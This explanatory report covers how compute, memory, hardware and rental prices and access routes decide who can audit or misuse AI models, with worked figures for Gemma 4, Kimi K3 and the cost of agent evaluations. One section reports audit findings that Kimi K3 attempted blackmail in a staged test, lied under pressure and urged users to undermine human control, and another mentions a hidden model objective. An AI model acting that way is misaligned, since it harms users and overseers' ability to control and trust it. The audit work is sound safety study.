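# How Computing Power and Hardware Decide Who Can Audit or Misuse AI Systems

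## What it takes to run, train and test an AI model

Compute means computing hardware and the time people use it, and anyone who works with an AI model needs some. A company training a large new model needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, while a student can try out a small one on a laptop. People who examine models for faults and people who use them to cause harm fall somewhere in between, and what they can do depends partly on how much compute they can pay for. An audit, which is a structured examination of an AI system by someone other than its developer, might take a few dollars' worth of questions or a rack of expensive chips. Access is also a limit, because many of the strongest models are kept on machines that their developers control, and outsiders can't buy access to the models' internals.

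A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. To produce text, a computer multiplies the parameters with an encoded version of the text so far to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. It repeats this for each new token. Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips that were first built for video games and can do many multiplications at once.

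### Memory

A GPU works fast only on numbers that sit in its own memory, so the first thing to ask about any model is whether it fits. The sum is simple:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Gemma 4 31B, a model that Google lets anyone download, has 31 billion parameters. In its standard form each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights need 62 GB of memory. At 8 bits they need 31 GB, and at 4 bits 15.5 GB. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so only the 4-bit version fits. Google's documentation gives higher figures (69.9, 34.9 and 17.5 GB) because it adds 20% for overhead. With that overhead included, the two sets of figures agree if Google is counting in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones.

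Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. This rounds their values, which can change what the model does. Google warns that compressing a finished model can degrade its quality, and offers versions that learned to compensate because their training simulated the rounding. The software company Red Hat made its own 4-bit version and tested it against the original on several tasks, according to Red Hat AI's *gemma-4-31B-it-NVFP4* (2026). An auditor who can afford to run only the 4-bit version may find faults that the full model doesn't have, or miss faults that it does.

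4-bit versions also vary in size. The Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, an issue of a newsletter on running models locally, lists one at 20.5 GB and another, from Nvidia, at 32.7 GB. Nvidia compressed its version very conservatively, so it wouldn't fit on the gaming card.

The weights are also not the whole load. While a model reads and writes, it keeps intermediate results for the text so far, and this working memory (the "key-value cache") grows with the length of the text. The Kaitchup worked out the amount from Gemma's published settings. Ten of the model's sixty layers keep 8,192 bytes for every token. The other fifty keep 16,384 bytes per token, but only for the latest 1,024 tokens. At the model's limit of 262,144 tokens, about the length of a long novel, that gives

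10 × 262,144 × 8,192 + 50 × 1,024 × 16,384 ≈ 22.3 billion bytes

which is more than the 4-bit weights themselves. A 4-bit Gemma with a full-length text therefore needs 37 to 40 GB. On the 24 GB card, with 17.5 GB already taken, the same arithmetic leaves room for something like 70,000 tokens, minus whatever the supporting software uses. That's plenty for a chat, and too little for an investigator who wants the model to read a whole case file at once.

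Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer must also store the corrections to the model's weights. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that the 31-billion-parameter model needs 73 GB to run at 16 bits and 293 GB to retrain in full. LoRA, a popular shortcut, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which Spheron estimates takes 110 GB. The two training figures are a vendor's rules of thumb (4 times and 1.5 times the running figure), so they are only rough estimates.

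### Operations

A model can run only if the hardware has enough memory. How long it takes depends largely on the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Running a model takes about 2 operations per token for each parameter in use, roughly one multiplication and one addition. For Gemma 4 31B, that is 62 billion operations per token, or 62 trillion for a thousand-token answer. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second.

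Training costs more per token. After the forward pass, which is the same computation as in running the model, comes a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two operations plus four makes six:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

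*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an Allen Institute for AI model with 32 billion parameters, whose main training phase covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. That phase took 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion operations, or about 10^24.

The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers (2025) describe a second way to calculate the same number, which is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. The Olmo team used 512 H100s for about 9.5 days and then 1,024 for another 35, or roughly 977,000 GPU-hours. At full speed those chips would have done 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the first method's estimate implies that they reached about 30% of their peak. This is within the usual range of 20% to 60% given by Erben and colleagues. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two methods differed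 by a factor of about 1.4. These figures are approximate, but accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^25.

The running formula counts only active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model uses just some of its parameters for each token, while an ordinary, or dense, model uses all of them. Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts in which each token uses four. The next token may use a different four, so all 128 have to be available.

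The design therefore saves operations but hardly any memory. Google's Gemma 4 family also includes such a model, with 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active ones, according to its model card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Per token it does about an eighth of the arithmetic of the 31-billion-parameter dense model, and it runs almost as fast as a model with 4 billion parameters. But at 16 bits it still needs 57.7 GB of memory by Google's count. Many of the largest downloadable models use this design, so they are cheap to run per token for a company that already owns the memory but unusable for anyone who can't afford it.

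### Money

Someone who rents chips pays an hourly rate for each GPU, while someone who sends text to a model on another company's machines, through a software interface called an API, pays by the token.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. Rates have risen since, so any dollar figure for compute needs a date. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the firm Silicon Data that put the H100 at close to $3 an hour in August 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate to $4.50 an hour from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The same training run would cost about $4.1 million at the first rate and $6.2 million at the second.

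Small jobs are still cheap. Spheron rents a 24 GB gaming card for $0.53 an hour, so running the 4-bit Gemma for a week costs about $89. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on gaming cards in 22,514 GPU-hours, for about $6,900. Buying hardware has become more expensive. The New Indian Express reports in *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* that a 96 GB workstation card now lists at $16,000, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. That card would hold the uncompressed Gemma 4 31B together with a full-length text.

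For light use, paying by the token is usually far cheaper than running the model yourself. To produce one token, a chip must read all the active parameters from its memory, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows that a host can serve many requests with the same read. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so with 62 GB of weights a single user gets at most 54 tokens a second, which at $3 an hour is around $15 per million tokens. By Erdil's formula, reading and arithmetic take equal time only when the chip handles about 300 requests together. Hosts don't always handle that many at once, but they handle enough that the much larger Llama 3 70B sold in 2024 for 90 cents per million tokens.

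The cost of an evaluation, a test run that measures what a model can or will do, is the number of tokens it uses times the price per token. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports a price of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. At that price, generating 5,000 conversations cost about $75. The paper isn't about evaluation, but this figure gives a rough idea of the cost of tests made up of simple exchanges. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours use far more tokens.

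Colette Kress said on Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May while GPU rental prices rose, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Querying a model is therefore getting cheaper, while work that needs a dedicated GPU is getting more expensive.

### Four ways of reaching a model

The price someone pays and what they can see both depend on how they access the model. Luo and colleagues sort models by how much their developers publish. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though usually not the training data. A few developers, including the Olmo team, also release the data and training code. The options in the first two rows below are available only to people who can get the weights.

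| Route | What the user sees | What the user can change | Who else can see the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Weights, internal activity, outputs | Anything, including the safeguards | Nobody |
| Rented hardware | The same | The same | The cloud company sees who pays, for which chips and for how long |
| Third-party host | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities | Prompts and settings, sometimes some retraining | The host can log prompts and outputs |
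| Developer's API | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities | Prompts and whatever else the developer allows | The developer can log everything and close the account |

Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies could help verify how much compute a customer used without seeing any proprietary information. That works well enough for spotting an enormous training run. It reveals little about a customer who rents two chips for a weekend, because removing a model's safeguards and testing them can produce much the same bill. The cloud company controls the machines, so a renter relies on the contract and technical protections for secrecy, while an owner can restrict physical access to the hardware.

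A third-party host chooses which version of a model to run. It may run a quantised copy or add its own filters and instructions, so an auditor who finds odd behaviour can't be sure whether the developer or the host caused it. A developer's API runs the developer's own version, but the developer can replace it between tests.

### Black-box and white-box access

Auditors call it black-box access when a person can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides the range between them into steps, starting with the reply, then the probabilities behind each word, then the inside of the model, layer by layer.

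Access between black-box and white-box is commonly called "grey-box", but the term has no settled meaning, so an auditor who is promised it should ask for a list of what it includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a partial view of the model's internals plus permission to retrain the model on custom data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a business has when it deploys someone else's model, with no view of the internals.

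The argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that nobody can test every input. A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and auditors who sample its outputs may never try that phrase. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. Because the first team also had the training data, its success can't be attributed to the weights alone. Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, since outsiders can already use an ordinary API to extract training data or train a copycat model, and deeper access exposes more.

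Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list the access that different auditors usually get. Developers' own teams have white-box access. Academics and civil society groups work from outside, as journalists normally do, and regulators and trusted private auditors get something in between. This list seems to overstate access to closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that private evaluators and other third parties often have only API access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Government testing institutes also mostly depend on the access developers agree to give.

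Anyone with enough memory to run an open-weight model has white-box access to it, whether they are a professor, a security team defending a company's network or a fraudster. They are limited by their hardware and their skill in using it, whereas access to a closed model depends first on the developer's permission. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the supply of compute and outsiders' access to models as separate unsolved problems. A university with a large cluster but no agreement with the developer can only send prompts to a closed model, while someone with a 24 GB graphics card and a downloaded copy of Gemma can read all its weights and change some of them without any company logging what they do.

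## Which models run on which hardware

Gemma 4 31B is a small model by the standards of late 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes open-weight models with about ninety times as many parameters, and a machine that can hold one costs about as much as a house. The table below sorts hardware by memory and gives examples of models that fit.

| Hardware | Memory | Open-weight models that fit | Price to buy | Price to rent, per hour |
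|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | 8 to 32 GB, shared with other programs | Hunyuan 4B; on a good laptop, Gemma 4 26B at 4 bits | Nothing extra | Not needed |
| One gaming card | 24 to 32 GB | Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B, both at 4 bits | Under $2,500 for 32 GB in August 2025 | $0.53 for 24 GB |
| One professional card | 80 to 288 GB | Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits; Inkling-Small at 4 bits | $16,000 for 96 GB | $3 to $4.50 for 80 GB |
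| One server with eight chips | 640 to 2,304 GB | Kimi K2.6; DeepSeek V4 Pro; Kimi K3 on the newest chips | Roughly $112,000 (for Kimi K2.6) to $272,000 (for Kimi K3) | $24 to $36 for eight H100s |
| Several servers | 2,256 GB and up | Kimi K3 on older chips, or for many users at once | Roughly $384,000 and up | $96 to $144 for 32 H100s |

The purchase prices in the last two rows are rough estimates because server makers mostly quote their prices privately. They cover enough 96 GB workstation cards, at $16,000 each, to hold the same amount of data, but not the computers needed to run them. The H100 rental prices use the two hourly rates from the second half of 2026, $3 and $4.50.

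Mixture-of-experts models suit laptops. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma takes about 13 GB at 4 bits, but the laptop reads only 1.9 GB for each token. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB a second can therefore produce at most about 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people usually read.

Some developers now publish both a small and a large version of a model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 in two versions, with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. The small one fits on a gaming graphics card and has a permissive licence, while the large one needs at least a server and has a licence that restricts commercial use.

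Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the middle of the table, can each run on eight chips. Kimi K2.6 is a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in April 2026. Its 4-bit files take 594 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves plenty for the text the model processes. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 960 GB. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes it working on eight of AMD's MI355X chips.

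### Kimi K3, worked out in full

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. AMD (2026) counted 1,560.86 GB from the headers of the released files. The widely circulated figure of 1.4 TB is too low. Moonshot AI's official model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the weights as MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and the lower figure allows half a byte for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

The extra 160 GB has two causes. MXFP4 stores the weights in blocks of 32, and each block carries an extra 8-bit number that sets its scale, so a weight really takes 4.25 bits. Moonshot also compressed only the experts that the router chooses among, and left nearly everything else at 16 bits. The dimensions in AMD's post give 92 layers with 896 such experts each, and about 33 million parameters per expert, which comes to 2.72 trillion. The rest of the model has about 57 billion. So:

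2.72 trillion × 4.25 bits ≈ 1,446 GB

57 billion × 16 bits ≈ 114 GB

The sum is about 1,560 GB, which matches the files.

Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have 1,536 GB of memory in total (192 GB each), which Spheron calculates is about 25 GB too little for the model. The actual shortfall is larger, because when eight chips share a model, each keeps its own copy of some parts. In AMD's layout, every chip holds 205 GB of weights, which is 13 GB more than a B200 has, and processing text takes additional memory.

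Eight chips with 288 GB of memory each, such as AMD's MI355X or Nvidia's B300, are enough to run Kimi K3. Long texts add little to the memory needed, because only 24 of the model's 93 layers store data for every token. AMD estimates that the maximum text of about a million tokens needs another 15.5 GB on each chip, which brings the total per chip to about 221 GB and leaves at least 67 GB for the supporting software. This is a calculation, and the configuration that AMD actually ran only allowed texts of up to 16,384 tokens. AMD checked that configuration on 1,319 school maths problems.

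Older chips can also run Kimi K3, but it takes more of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists two servers of H200s as a verified set-up. Spheron gives a set-up of four servers of H100s (32 chips), which would cost $2,300 to $3,500 a day at the rates above.

Much larger figures also circulate. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3 in its report on open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Nvidia publishes set-ups with 16, 32 and 48 chips. These figures are for companies that have to answer many customers quickly at the same time, which an auditor doesn't have to do. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips gave each user 118 tokens a second, or 370 when a small helper model predicted several tokens ahead for the large one to check. Someone with a few thousand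 test prompts could manage with much lower speeds, so the eight-chip figure is closer to what an auditor needs than these production figures.

Sources also disagree about how many parameters are active for each token. The model card gives 104 billion, as does NVIDIA's version of it, and AMD gives about 103 billion. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, gives about 50 billion. The lower figure probably comes from counting only the experts that the router picks:

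92 layers × 16 experts × 33 million ≈ 49 billion

The other 55 billion or so parameters are in parts of the model that work on every token, such as the attention layers. Counting only 50 billion therefore underestimates the arithmetic by half. The model needs about 208 billion operations per token, a little over three times as many as Gemma 4 31B, although it takes a hundred times the memory.

Storing Kimi K3 is far easier than running it. The files fit on a 2 TB disk and take about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection. Many people who can't run the model today can still keep a copy, and Moonshot can't take those copies back.

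### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. It again has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot built it by training Kimi K3 further and replacing some of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation on long texts.

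IT之家 reports that the weights need 5.6 TB of memory at 16 bits and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure seems to assume half a byte per parameter, the same assumption that produced a wrong figure for Kimi K3. If Moonshot used the same storage format as before, the files take about 1.56 TB, and the model needs eight 288 GB chips, like its predecessor.

Most people who want to try Kimi K3.1 Pro will pay by the token instead of renting chips. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for Kimi K3. Renting 32 H100s for an hour costs as much as 9.6 million output tokens, so an auditor who only wants to read the model's answers has little reason to rent them.

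### Slow and cheap machines

A model can run from a server's ordinary memory instead of GPU memory, with the main processor doing most of the computation and a single old graphics card handling the parts of the model that every token uses. A used server with 768 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6.

Running a model from an older server's memory is slow. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the server must read some 19 GB per token at 4 bits. An older server reads perhaps 100 to 200 GB a second, which limits it to five to ten tokens a second, and about four is realistic after the usual losses.

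At that speed the machine writes about 345,000 tokens a day. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an independent audit with roughly 6,000 prompts. Asking each one once, with answers of 1,000 tokens, would take the old server 17 days. That is slow, but an academic with one question and some lab space could manage it. Many of the prompts are multiple-choice questions, which take far fewer tokens when the model doesn't reason at length first. The server's owner also has full white-box access and could record what happens inside the model on a few hundred prompts within days.

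Slow machines are a much bigger problem for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. A task that requires writing a million tokens would take almost three days on a slow machine, compared with less than two and a half hours at the 118 tokens a second that vLLM measured for Kimi K3. An auditor would find it impractical to repeat such a task fifty times on the slow machine.

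The same limits apply to misuse. Generating one set of dangerous instructions takes a few minutes, and generating a thousand fraudulent messages of 300 tokens each takes less than a day. No company sees the requests or the output. Low speed hinders automated attacks that need many steps and any misuse that requires responding to a victim in real time.

A user in Moonshot AI's forum on Hugging Face asked whether Kimi K3 could run this way on a workstation with 1 TB of ordinary memory and two 32 GB gaming cards. The official files are too large for that machine and would have to shrink to about 3 bits per parameter. A third-party version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, would take roughly 870 GB if all its weights were stored at 2.5 bits, so in theory it would load. But it may differ too much from the official model for an audit of it to apply to Kimi K3.

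### How far cheap hardware trails the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time.

Epoch's data cover four measures, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on it in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. But a model of that size fits on the card only when compressed, so a home user may get somewhat less than the published score.

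Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Epoch's data include Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, Hunyuan 4B scored 52% and Claude 77%.

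For open-weight models of any size, the gap is shorter. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average of these lags.

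A closed model can lead by a few points without being "significantly" ahead, because the scores are uncertain. The gap looks longer on the scores alone. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 points in April 2026, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the open model was at least five months behind.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and by 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would explain the difference, although the private benchmarks may instead test different skills.

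The most recent estimates differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that frontier models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models, which many people believe they train on. At that time, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

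An open model can be three months behind closed models and still score 18 points lower. Raschka's method measures how long ago the frontier passed a given score, so if closed models have improved very quickly since then, the open model is far behind in ability but only a little behind in time. The nine-month figure is also a forecast, unlike Raschka's, which is measured. The gap in points is probably more important to an auditor, because it gives some indication of what the closed model can do that the open one can't.

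None of these recent figures is for a gaming card, and the models with the shortest lag need eight of the newest chips. Mozilla's September report, as Tom's Hardware describes it, comes closest to giving separate figures for smaller hardware. The best open model that fitted on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, 10 points behind the leader, and the best on one GPU scored 40, 23 points behind. The best open model of any size was only three points behind. Mozilla evidently did not count Kimi K3 as a one-server model, though AMD's figures show that it loads on one. These scores can't be compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 in November, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between.

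### The best open models are getting harder to run

The best open-weight models need more and more hardware to run, even though the hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Kimi K2.6 needed 594 GB in April 2026, and Kimi K3 needed 1,561 GB in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Memory on gaming cards has grown only from 24 GB to 32 GB.

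Memory has also become more expensive. A shortage of memory chips developed in 2026 as data centres bought up supply, and it's probably one reason the price of the 96 GB workstation card has nearly doubled since March 2025. Kimi K2.6 fits on seven of these cards, which would have cost $60,000 at the launch price. Kimi K3 needs seventeen, which cost $272,000 at the new price. The larger model size accounts for a bit more of that increase than the higher card price does.

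An auditor has to run the particular model that people are worried about and can't substitute a smaller one, while a fraudster can use any model that is good enough for the job. Models that run on a gaming card have for some time been good enough to write convincing emails. Rising hardware costs for the most demanding models are therefore a bigger obstacle for auditors than for many misusers, though misuse that needs the best open model is an exception.

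### Does a copy behave like the original?

People who can't afford to run the full model use a compressed copy or someone else's server. An auditor who does either may get results that don't apply to the model the public uses.

Whether a compressed model matches the original depends on who compressed it and when. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits from the stage at which the model learned to follow instructions. The 4-bit files are therefore the original, and an auditor loses nothing by running them. A 4-bit copy of a model that its developer finished at 16 bits does differ from the original, as does a 2.5-bit copy of Kimi K3.

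Rounding a model's numbers can change which requests it refuses, even when it still scores well on ordinary tasks. The first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer may be almost equally probable, so a small rounding error can change which one the model produces. Across many prompts, some refusals may become answers and some answers may become refusals, so the average barely changes. Safety auditors are interested in the requests that the model used to refuse and now answers.

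Auditors can cheaply check a small model's compressed version against the original. The uncompressed Gemma 4 31B fits on one rented H100, so an auditor who did the main work on a gaming card can rerun a sample of the prompts on the full version for a few dollars and count how many answers change. The same comparison for the 2.5-bit Kimi K3 requires one or two servers, or a host that runs the official files.

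Hosts bring their own differences, as Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 shows. He ran the same tests through Moonshot's own service and through Together, a third-party host that used the official weights. The results could easily have come from two different models:

| Test | Moonshot's service | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Score for honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
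| Tries to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

Moonshot's service had a filter in front of the model and let the model reason before answering. Through Together there was no filter, and Agarwal switched the reasoning off. Because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, most of the results can't be attributed to any one of them, so the audit doesn't show that Together's copy was faulty.

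The refusals are an exception. Moonshot's service returned no text for most of the harmless requests and for 93% of the harmless questions from a biology test. A model's refusal normally includes an explanation, so Agarwal attributes the blanks to the filter. An auditor who used only Moonshot's service and counted blanks as refusals would have described Kimi K3 as far too cautious, although the model itself refused 4% of such requests.

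Running Together's copy with reasoning switched on would have separated some of the causes. Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 works out to $15 per million output tokens, so 6,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $90, and hardware wasn't the obstacle.

Hosts can also differ in less visible ways. In its model card, Moonshot tells developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it in every later turn, because Kimi K3 was trained with that reasoning available. Software that drops the reasoning to save tokens runs the model under conditions that were absent from its training. Agarwal's tests had only one turn, so they avoided this problem, but an audit of long conversations or agents could easily run into it. Epoch AI seems to take such differences seriously, since it names the host beside some of the open-weight models in its data.

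The original model needs its own test whether a compressed copy passes or fails. But the compressed copy is the right version to test for what criminals could do at home, because it's the one that fits on their graphics cards. Tests through Moonshot's service cover the model as customers get it, with the filter. They are weak evidence of how the model behaves once someone downloads the weights and runs them without the filter.

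An audit report should name the host, the number of bits per weight, the reasoning setting and any filter, so that others can repeat the test. An auditor who has the model's files can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one weight does. A host's customers can't compute one because they don't have the files.

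## What an evaluation costs and what a small budget misses

For a list of single questions, an evaluation costs the number of tokens times the price per token. Many tests of dangerous abilities have an agent work on one task for hours, several times over, and then the sum has more parts:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + GPU time

A model's output is partly random, so evaluators run each task more than once. Grading costs money when a second model or a human expert has to read the results. GPU time adds to the cost when the task itself involves training or running a model.

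The price is the hardest part to estimate, because developers charge several rates for the same model. An agent's software resends the task's history to the model at each step, and developers charge much less for text that their machines have just processed, known as cached input. Willison (2026), who tracks model prices on a blog, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input.

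A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, gives an idea of the usual mix. In the test, called Zero Energy, the model has to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is $2.30 per million tokens. At the full input price of $8 per million, the run would have cost $585. If AISI paid list prices, at least three quarters of the tokens were cached, because even with no output, an average of $2.30 requires 75% of tokens at the cached price of $0.40 and 25% at $8. An auditor whose software fails to reuse the cache could pay more than three times as much for the same test.

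The formula leaves out the work of building the test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and then ran GPT-6.2 Astra through it twelve times for roughly $2,000. Many university groups could pay for the runs, but far fewer could build the network.

### What well-known tests cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices that the EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group, collected for more than a dozen tests. The table gives some of these prices, with AISI's newer figure at the bottom.

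| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Models and rates behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 | Mostly 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 |
| GAIA | One agent on 165 research and web tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | The same |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | o1, with o3-mini as grader |
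| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 | o1-preview; A10 chips at $1.50 an hour |
| The Well | One new model design on 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 | H100s at $2.50 an hour |
| Zero Energy | One agent attacking one network | $168 (median) | GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 |

The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task. The average run cost under $2, but costs varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate what each task cost. On a 50-task set of real software bugs, a task cost from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. The median cost of running one agent through seven of the benchmarks was about $800.

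The most expensive runs didn't get the best scores. A GAIA run with OpenAI's o3 that cost $2,828, apparently the one behind the record figure, got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another agent got 57.6% for $1,686. Much of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. On a web-browsing test, one combination of scaffold and model scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. An auditor with little money can therefore save a lot by trying a few scaffolds on a handful of tasks first.

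PaperBench shows all the parts of the formula. Each of the 20 papers takes about $400 of model use, $66 of grading and 12 hours on an A10, a small data-centre GPU:

20 × ($400 + $66 + 12 × $1.50) = $9,680

This is close to the coalition's rounded figure. Because many groups couldn't afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that grades only the code, without running it, and costs about $4,200.

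Nearly all these prices are for models that developers have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 and $40. The most expensive run on the software bugs cost $1,600 with Opus 4.1, and the same number of tokens would cost about $850 with either of the newer models. About $2,800 of MLE-Bench's $5,500 cost is for model use, which covers 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, those tokens would cost $1,620 even without caching.

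Tests that need GPUs have instead become more expensive. The Well takes 12 hours of training for each combination of 16 datasets and five settings, or 960 H100-hours in total. At late-2026 rates of $3 to $4.50 an hour, that costs $2,880 to $4,320, up from the $2,400 that the coalition calculated in April.

Newer models may also use more tokens, so the cost of an old evaluation can't be updated just by applying lower token prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark records with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. Token prices generally fell, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. The leaderboard doesn't yet show whether this is also true of 2026 models, because by April it had paused new evaluations to work on reliability. Among the newer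 figures, the most useful guide to the cost of a long test is Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $429 per solved run.

### Repeated runs

The leaderboard ran nearly every combination of agent and task once. According to the Hugging Face article, running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, and eight PaperBench runs for a single agent would cost more than $75,000.

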